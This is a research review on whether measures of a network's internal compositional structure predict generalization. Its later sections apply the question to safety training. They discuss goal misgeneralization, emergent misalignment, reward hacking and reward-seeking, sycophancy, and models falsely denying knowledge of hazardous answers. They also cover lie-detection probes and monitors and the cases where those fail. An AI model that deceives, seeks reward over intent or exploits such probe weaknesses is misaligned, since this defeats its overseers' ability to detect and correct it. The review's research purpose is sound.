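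A predictor used to forecast a model's behaviour before release doesn't have to cause that behaviour, but its relationship to the behaviour has to be stable. Red hair predicts a response to painkillers because both have a common genetic cause, so dyeing someone's hair would not change the response. Similarly, an attention pattern may be a good predictor in networks that developed it on their own but useless in networks trained to display it. A predictor with a causal role is safer, provided that it plays the same role on unfamiliar inputs.

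Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They illustrate the last requirement with a case where a neuron makes a translation masculine, every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. Familiar data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. The two interpretations predict different translations for a female doctor, so the example has the same form as the bracket test.

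### How much of this is compositional structure?

The bracket experiment tests whether networks have learned a rule about nested structure, which is one ingredient of compositional language. But a hierarchical head tracks only the sign of a running count. Finding one doesn't show that the network's internal code is made of reusable parts, and the general attention statistics predicted the rule just as well. The result is better evidence that a network's internals can reveal which rule it has learned than it is for any structure score.

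Counterfactual simulation partly measures compositional structure. It takes the part of a model's representation that stands for one variable, combines it with the rest of the representation from another prompt, and checks whether the result still works. If it does, at least one part of the representation can be recombined freely. But the score covers only one variable on one prompt, and most of the test prompts changed something irrelevant, such as the currency, instead of combining familiar parts in a new way. The markers used by Chou and colleagues measure how images of a class spread out in a network's representation, and the network could score well on them without encoding colour and shape separately.

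### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public competition in this kind of forecasting. Entrants would receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a language model that solves it, then predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for example through new numbers or rewording. They would be allowed to use the model's internals. The proposal describes its goal as aligned with the work of Li and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. The Fields Model Initiative's website for the challenge lists the closing workshop for December 11, 2026.

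In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, from a model's activations, how long a reference model would reason about a problem. They then predicted that answers to easier problems would survive changes. On the hidden validation sets, this was right in 10 of 14 cases for small models and 14 of 21 in the main contest. That was only one or two cases better than giving one fixed answer for each model, or for each reasoning setting of the largest one, which was right in 9 and 12 cases.

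On 34 labelled cases for small models, the probe did much better (AUC 0.88), but the team had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as safer. On a different collection of mathematics problems, the relationship reversed and the AUC fell to 0.35, worse than guessing. The team attributes most of the reversal to differences in which changes to the problems determined the labels. In the olympiad problems, the decisive change was most often an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. In the other collection, it was usually a different kind of rewrite, which the organizers had applied more often to easy problems. A predictor that works for one kind of shift may therefore fail for another.

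The team also tested whether the model uses what the probe found. They pushed one model's activations along the probe's direction, at a single layer and strength. This changed the probe's readings in later layers but not how long the model reasoned. The probe was predictive, but this test did not show that the model uses the direction it found.

Their other attempts show how easily such signs can mislead. Of the twenty rejected hypotheses they list, several reached an AUC above 0.73 before failing a further test. They also re-examined the organizers' baseline probe, which Štefánik and colleagues had reported as 58% accurate, against 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy averaged 50% across layers, and the 58% came from picking the best layer after seeing the results. When the team chose the layer without using the test cases, accuracy was 55%.

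The labels may leave little for model internals to explain. In all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so whether an answer survived seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model. A method can do well on this data by recognizing fragile problems, even if it can't tell a model that reasons soundly from one that doesn't.

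## Does a structure score add to what accuracy and training data already reveal?

Few studies have checked whether a structure score helps predict generalization once accuracy on familiar data, model size and the variety of the training data are known. The strongest correlations between structure and generalization come from experiments in which the networks differed in size or in the variety of their training data, so those differences could explain much of the correlation. Among networks of the same size trained on the same data, the results range from almost no correlation to a strong one.

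Incremental prediction is the improvement that a new measure brings to an existing forecast. It matters here because the rival predictors are easy to obtain. A developer knows the model's size and what went into the training set, and has usually already measured accuracy on familiar data.

### How a common cause creates a correlation

Suppose researchers train many networks to recognise coloured shapes, and some networks see more colour-shape combinations than others. This variety correlates at 0.8 with the networks' structure scores and at 0.9 with their accuracy on new combinations. Structure and accuracy will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, even if they have no other connection. A partial correlation removes the part that variety explains. With S for structure, A for accuracy and V for variety:

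partial correlation = (r_SA − r_SV × r_AV) / √[(1 − r_SV²)(1 − r_AV²)]

In this example, variety alone explains 81% of the variation in accuracy (0.9²). The value of the structure score depends on how far the raw correlation departs from 0.72:

| Raw correlation, structure and accuracy | Partial correlation | Variation explained by variety and structure together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.46 | 85% |
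| 0.72 | 0 | 81% |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 83% |

A raw correlation of 0.80 looks impressive, but the score improves the forecast by only two percentage points.

Structure could still matter even if the partial correlation is zero, because more varied training data might improve generalization by giving networks a more compositional code. The structure score would then be redundant for a developer who knows the training data, but still useful to an outside tester who doesn't.

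### Accuracy on familiar data

For many shifts in the data, ordinary test accuracy leaves almost nothing to explain. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. They first converted accuracies with the probit transform, which expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The points then often fell close to a straight line:

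| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs in many classes) | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 0.881 with pretraining, 0.536 without |
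| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of images with random noise | 0.44 |

In the tests on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy on familiar images leaves less than 1% of the total variation for any other predictor to explain. On noisy images, it leaves more than half. There was also no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar tissue samples and accuracy on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar samples scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones.

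Miller and colleagues partly explain this. They prove that, in a simplified model of the data, a nearly straight line appears if the direction of the shift is chosen independently of the models being tested. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the line can disappear. Unlike the shifts in the table, many tests of compositional generalization resemble the adversarial case, because researchers choose inputs on which a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer.

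Newer work suggests that the benchmarks themselves produce much of the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, which are cues that happen to go with the right answer in training. When a shift meets their conditions, the correlation disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed it, which suggests these benchmarks don't test for reliance on spurious features.

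Averages can also hide exceptions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched benchmarks for groups of test examples where models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. Such a search tends to find some exceptions by chance, but these groups had recognisable themes and sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation between familiar and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

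Other rival predictors use unlabelled examples of the unfamiliar data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes one based on how often pairs of models give the same answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when the test data broke a strong spurious correlation. Within single image categories, where no such correlation existed, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.64 to 0.79. Existing predictors are therefore weakest where two rules fit the training data, as in the bracket experiment, so a structure score would be most valuable there.

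### Runs that match on familiar data

The clearest case where a structure score could add information is an experiment in which in-distribution accuracy and training data barely varied. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model, 100 times from the same pretrained weights and on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

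On familiar data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

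Accuracy on familiar data, model size and training variety can't explain this spread. But the spread was large in only one of the six main categories of test sentence, and guessing would score 50%. Since no run reliably got the swapped sentences right, an internal predictor would mostly have to separate runs that always relied on the shortcut from runs that sometimes avoided it.

McCoy and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with a similar pattern. Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on familiar data, but on one unfamiliar test their accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few did well.

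The BERT runs do differ in an internal property. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the loss landscape, which is the training error plotted over all possible weights. Runs that relied on shared words lay in a different basin, or low region, of this landscape from runs that used sentence structure. Sorting the runs by basin gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by test behaviour. However, finding out which basin is better would require testing at least one run on unfamiliar sentences. The basins also reflect only a difference in weights, which doesn't establish that one group has a more compositional code.

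### Model size and training variety

Redhardt and colleagues report some of the strongest correlations between internal structure and generalization, but size and variety changed along with structure. Their networks learned families of tasks built from shared modules. Each module was a set of weights, and adding several modules together gave a small network whose outputs the trained network had to reproduce. The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the possible tasks.

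One measure of structure is how well a linear decoder can identify a task's modules from a network's activations. The decoder's success explained 94% to 100% of the variation in generalization when the share of held-out tasks varied, and 84% to 93% when model size varied. Networks that failed to generalize lost information about the modules in their deeper layers, even if they had received the list of modules as input.

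The number of training tasks or the model's size alone might have predicted these results just as well. With three runs per condition, the experiment is also too small to show whether the decoder can rank networks of the same size trained on the same tasks. The researchers scored the decoder on held-out tasks, so its score partly measures generalization itself.

They also applied the method to four image generators, using 27 kinds of prompt, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Within each generator, the decoder's success explained 49% to 76% of the variation in how often the images were right. Size and training data can't explain this relationship, because each comparison involves a single model, but the difficulty of the prompts could. The four generators tended to fail on the same kinds of prompt, so one generator's failures might be predictable from another's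 without examining the internals of either.

Training variety was an even clearer common cause in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, in which Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained image classifiers from scratch. Quadrupling the number of images without adding new combinations barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on combinations missing from training. Adding combinations improved both accuracy and structure:

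| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a readout trained on all combinations | Linear factorization | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little sign of it | About the same as guessing |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | Begins to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

Structure and accuracy rise together here, as in the invented example. The researchers measured structure on images that included the new combinations, and they used accuracy on new combinations to choose which checkpoint of each network to analyse. Both choices make the link weaker evidence that structure can predict accuracy on new combinations.

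Their theory suggests that a structure score might also indicate how much varied data a new readout will need. If a representation is perfectly factorized, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, a new readout trained on only two combinations per value can handle all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. Readouts built this way from pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90% accuracy for some concepts, such as colour and background, but not for all.

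Model size and the number of training tasks are also imperfect predictors. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks, showed no noticeable gain on new combinations when models trained on 100,000 examples grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks generalized poorly if a module was missing from training, or if the modules fell into separate groups that never appeared together. A fair baseline should include such gaps in coverage as well as the amount of data.

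### What happens when the rivals are constant

The main studies differ in what varied between the networks they compared:

| Study | What differed between networks | Link between structure and generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Redhardt and colleagues | Share of tasks in training, or model size | 84% to 100% of variation explained |
| *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* | Share of combinations in training | Both rise together |
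| *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* | Size, training data and training method | Positive trend |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Random starting point, within each setting | Significant in 4 of 141 settings |
| Conklin and Smith, on CFQ | Random starting point | Correlation of 0.65 in ten runs |
| Cheng and colleagues | Random starting point, and possibly the strength of exploration | Correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 |

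The correlations from networks with different training data may be stronger partly because those networks cover a wider range of structure and accuracy. Only the last three studies come close to testing whether structure adds information, and they disagree. In the most favourable result, from Cheng and colleagues, adding topsim to accuracy on familiar objects raises the share of variation explained from about 56% to about 78%.

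*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether measures of a model's representations add predictive value, although these measures describe general shape, not compositional structure. One measure, effective rank, is roughly the number of directions that a model's vectors use. It had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' loss (prediction error) on computer code, the unfamiliar data in this test, but the partial correlation was only 0.12. Adding effective rank to a forecast made it slightly worse, and loss on familiar data was the better predictor.

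However, the correlation depended heavily on the method of adjustment. When the researchers removed the expected part of the loss in two other ways, they got correlations of 0.002 and 0.80. A statement that a study "controlled for" size or accuracy therefore means little without a description of the method.

The geometric markers that Chou and colleagues tested in image classifiers did better. Accuracy on familiar images correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance on new object classes, so adjusting for accuracy would change little. The training settings could still affect both geometry and generalization.

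Li and colleagues found that forecasts from attention patterns beat forecasts from training settings only when those settings were new to the forecaster. They also compared networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group where the networks followed different rules, the typical network without a hierarchical head did no better than the bottom quarter of those with one. This is good evidence that a network's internals can add information, though attention patterns are not a structure score.

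### A decisive comparison

A direct test would combine these designs:

1. Train networks of several sizes on training sets with different amounts of variety, using many random starting points for each combination.
2. Choose one structure score in advance and compute it only on combinations that appeared in training.
3. Using some of the networks, fit one forecast of accuracy on new combinations from familiar accuracy, size and variety, and a second that also includes the structure score.
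4. Compare the errors of the two forecasts on the remaining networks, including sizes and training sets that the fitting left out.

The baseline has to allow for a curved relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. If the two accuracies lie on a line with a slope of 0.7 after the probit transform, a rise in familiar accuracy from 50% to 59% adds about 6 points on unfamiliar data, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds about 13. A baseline that assumes equal gains would make systematic errors, and a structure score could predict those errors without containing any new information.

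The test also needs about 90 networks, far more than ten, to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with three other predictors in the baseline. This estimate uses the same z conversion as for the earlier studies.

Part of the test requires no new training, because McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 BERT runs. Researchers could compute Murty and colleagues' tree score for each run on familiar sentences and check whether it predicts which runs fail when subject and object are swapped.

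## Can structure scores predict whether safety training will hold in new situations?

Structure scores might help developers decide where to test a model's safety training, but so far they give little reason to trust that training in untested situations. The studies discussed above computed structure scores for invented languages, pictures, commands and database queries, not for how a model represents honesty, refusal or harm. The closest evidence comes from probes designed to detect lying inside language models, and these often fail on new kinds of lie. A more basic problem is that a structure score might predict that a model will recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, but not how it will respond.

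Suppose safety training includes requests for help with poisoning in English and with burglary in English and Swahili, but not with poisoning in Swahili. If the model represents each request as one vector for the type of harm plus one for the language, the vector for the missing request equals English poisoning plus Swahili burglary minus English burglary. Whatever triggers refusal of the English poisoning request should also respond to the Swahili one. The proposal is to measure how closely the model follows this structure on familiar requests and use that score to predict whether it will refuse unfamiliar ones.

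### What would the parts be?

Researchers generate pictures of coloured shapes from a complete list of parts, but safety has no such list until someone writes one. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. These give 180 possible combinations. A language model then wrote realistic conversations from pairs of descriptions.

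Traits change with their setting much more than colours do. Blue looks about the same on a circle as on a triangle, but truthfulness might mean withdrawing a claim about a clinical trial in one conversation and separating measured results from assumed ones in another. The 15 traits are also only one way to divide up good behaviour, so a different list could give the same model a different score.

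Some safety properties depend on how the parts relate to each other. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. For a model that has a belief about some claim, there are four cases:

| Model's belief | Model's statement | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Asserts it | No |
| The claim is true | Denies it | Yes |
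| The claim is false | Asserts it | Yes |
| The claim is false | Denies it | No |

Lying has the same exclusive-or pattern as the lamp code. If a model encoded only its belief and its statement, in separate directions, its code would get a perfect structure score, but no linear readout could pick out the lies. For that, the model would also need a feature for the mismatch between belief and statement. Refusal can have the same problem. A question about dangerous doses is ordinary from a nurse but alarming from someone who has just threatened a relative.

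### A skill can carry over without the intended goal

A model with the right parts may generalize well and still behave badly. In goal misgeneralization, a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Langosco and colleagues (2022). An agent earned rewards for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

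A structure score wouldn't reveal this problem, because the agent could represent the coin and the right-hand wall in perfectly separate, reusable ways, and those representations would help it reach either one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity with coloured shapes. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some agents on a second object. Finally, they tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. For example, an agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a red ring and a black cross.

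The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a chess-style rating for each agent, and the ratings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a second object, agents also kept some of their preference for the first object's features, and reversing the training order could change their final preferences.

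The reward for reaching a red cross doesn't favour crosses over red things. An agent that represents colour and shape separately could prefer either, so a score for that separation can't predict its choice. Training history was more useful here. Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences from their sequence of training goals, using a model with only a few variables. Earlier training seems to matter for language models too. In a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of their behavioural guidelines changed how they generalized from later alignment training.

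Broad generalization can also spread bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated areas. Jagadeesh and colleagues list harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research among the effects found in this and later work. One proposed explanation is that narrow training selects a harmful persona that shapes the model's behaviour everywhere. If so, the persona is a reusable part, and the damage spreads because the model reuses it.

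Jagadeesh and colleagues found that good behaviour can spread as well. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded desirable traits. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on three. In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

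In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was too poor for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

These experiments show that traits can carry over to new domains, but not that internal structure predicts when this will happen, because they compared behaviour rather than structure scores. A single score also may not cover safety as a whole. In the original study, the average correlation between different alignment evaluations was 0.107 across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's result on one evaluation is a weak predictor of its result on another.

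### Varied training may favour reward-seeking

In several earlier studies, more varied training data improved both structure and generalization. Variety may have a drawback in safety training, because it could encourage a model to think about its grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. A reward-seeking model can still behave well. For example, it might avoid cheating on a programming test only because it expects the grader to notice.

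*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

To see why, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread equally over 10 environments. At most 100 updates can reinforce a habit that works in only one environment. With 100 environments, that falls to 10. Working out what the grader rewards can work in every environment, so all 1,000 updates can reinforce it in both cases. *Physics of RL* analyses a toy model of this process and similarly concludes that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to dominate.

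*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same kind of selection inside a network by tracking individual internal features while a model learns to solve school mathematics problems. The direction in which training moved a feature was associated with whether that feature initially correlated with higher or lower reward, though the size of the change varied. This is a forecast from a model's internals, but it depends on a feature's link to reward, not on compositional structure.

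The evidence that real models become reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some closely related motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks from it.

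A reward-seeking model needs a good representation of harm, because it has to predict which answers a grader will penalize. It could therefore have the same structure score as a model that refuses because the request is harmful, and give the same refusals throughout training. The two would behave differently only when the reward-seeking model predicted that a grader would reward compliance, or that its answer would not be graded. If varied training improves the representation of harm and also encourages reward-seeking, the structure score could rise while the safety training becomes less likely to hold in new situations.

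### How well do probes for lying transfer?

Researchers have tested many internal measures of honesty on unfamiliar data. Most are linear probes, which use a model's activations to estimate how likely a statement is to be false or dishonest. The usual metric is again the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the probe gives every lie a higher score than every honest answer.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, using five kinds of true and false statements, including facts, logic and fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and did well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements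 went against the user's expectations.

How well a probe transfers between kinds of data is close to a structure score for honesty. If a model represented every statement as a truth vector plus a topic vector, the step from false to true would be the same for every topic, and a probe trained on one topic should work on all of them. The failure on sycophantic lies suggests that the model's representation isn't this simple. Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but training on one kind of data doesn't reliably find it.

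Ying and colleagues also report a similarity measure that predicts how well probes transfer between datasets. For each pair of datasets, they compared the probe trained on the first with the probe trained on the second, giving more weight to directions in which the second dataset varies. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

The 98% is less useful than it sounds. With probe directions w₁ and w₂, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, the measure is:

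similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is exactly the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. The second probe is nearly perfect on that data because it was trained on the same kind, so the measure amounts to checking the first probe's answers against nearly correct labels. A developer who had such a probe for the unfamiliar situation would not need the forecast.

One comparison by Ying and colleagues does connect internal structure with behaviour. Probes for other kinds of truth worked better on sycophantic lies in base models, which have had no training as assistants, than in chat models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 after this training. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the training might have caused the change in structure and the sycophancy separately.

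Al Zami and colleagues studied a harder case, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced. In one of its datasets, the models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that earlier checks showed they could answer. On this dataset, the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 for Llama-3.3-70B, which means it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the answers well, but at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, it detected none of the lies.

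They tried to improve on this by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between its average activations in the two roles. On three of the four models, this "persona direction" transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. But it seems to have responded mostly to wording. Of Llama's 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 were denials such as "I do not know the answer", and checking for such a denial alone gives an AUC of 0.916. When lies and honest denials used the same words, the main persona directions did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen.

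Another direction, which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, did better in this case. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third. This fits the table of beliefs and statements. If every statement is a denial, a lie differs from an honest answer only in the model's knowledge, so one direction is enough to separate them. However, at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors in the researchers' strictest comparison caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

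Good transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.0 for a probe transferred between geography, science and history. But all the lies came from the same role-play prompt and all the honest answers from short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Similar problems have occurred with refusal, including the chat-specific feature that Lee and colleagues describe.

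Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that developers should match probes to particular threats. A universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, although their synthetic tests suggest that developers can reach it when they know the type of deception in advance.

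Like counterfactual simulation, these probes inspect a model while it answers, so they don't forecast its behaviour before release. Internal methods are already used for monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

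### How often would a good score mislead?

Even if researchers found a structure score that correlated with how well safety training generalizes, the correlation would have to be very high before a good score could replace testing.

If the score S and generalization G both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal with correlation r, then, in units of standard deviations from the average:

G = rS + √(1 − r²) · N

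Here N stands for everything the score misses, and is independent of S. Plot each model as a point, with S on one axis and N on the other. The points spread equally in every direction around the centre. Models with above-median scores fill half of the plane, which is an angle of 180 degrees. Those that nevertheless generalize worse than the median fill a wedge with an angle of arccos(r). So the share of high-scoring models that disappoint is arccos(r) / 180°:

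| Correlation | Angle of the wedge | Above-median scorers that generalize below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.43 | 64.5° | 36% |
| 0.6 | 53.1° | 30% |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 20% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10% |

The correlation of 0.43 comes from the 80 runs of the game about elasticity and friction. Cheng and colleagues found correlations just above 0.8. The correlation of 0.65 on CFQ had an interval from 0.03 to 0.91, which corresponds to error rates from 49% to 14%. An error rate of 1% would require a correlation of about 0.9995.

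The median is also a poor safety standard. If every model generalizes badly, as on CFQ, a model can beat the median and still generalize badly. Generalization is also not always a matter of degree. Li and colleagues found that their bracket networks fell into clusters that followed different rules, with relatively few in between. If safety training produces similar clusters, a model that was wrongly forecast to be safe might follow the wrong rule almost every time, rather than do slightly worse than expected.

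### Training for a higher score

Training a model directly for a higher structure score could break the correlation that made the score useful. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, compares the general problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

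Training can raise a linear factorization score just as easily, without reducing the unexplained variance. Suppose a model's representations of requests have a total variance of 10, and separate vectors for harm and language explain half of it. The score is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. If training makes the language vectors much longer, it might add 90 units of variance that the vectors explain perfectly. The score would rise to 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. But the 5 unexplained units would remain, and they may be why the model fails to recognise some harms in some languages.

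Uselis, Dittadi and Oh's rescaling blocks this shortcut. Other shortcuts may remain, and training would reward any that raised the score more easily than real improvement would. Tree reconstruction error has an even simpler shortcut, since giving every input the same code earns a perfect score.

Training for structure can still be worthwhile. When Lepori and colleagues rewarded vision transformers for separating shape from colour, accuracy on new pairs rose by ten points. But after such training, a high score partly reflects the training itself, so the earlier correlation no longer shows how well the model will generalize. Choosing among models that were never trained on the score is safer because it preserves the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, a model two standard deviations above average on the score should be about 1.2 standard deviations above average in generalization.

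### Choosing where to test

A score that is too weak to certify a model could still guide testing. If a developer could thoroughly test a model on only 60 of the 180 combinations of trait and domain from the OpenAI study, a random choice would include about 6 of the 18 on which the model behaves worst. If a score for each combination correlated at 0.6 with behaviour, again assuming joint normality, the 60 lowest-scoring combinations would include about 14 of the 18.

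A structure score would have to correlate with whether safety training holds across different situations within one model. Most of the earlier studies instead measured correlations across models or training runs. The score would also have to predict better than measures that are easier to obtain, such as how often each combination occurred in training.

An outside tester may not know what the training data contained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. A tester with access to the model before and after such training could use these traces to identify what the training covered, then focus tests on other subjects. Broad safety training might not leave such clear traces.

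Choosing which combinations to test doesn't solve the problem of goals, so the tests would have to include cases where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. For example, a tester could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method and lead the model to believe that its grader prefers a harmful answer. The developer would also need to test a random sample of the 120 higher-scoring combinations. About 4 of the 18 worst combinations would be among those 120, and without the sample nobody could tell whether the score predicted anything.
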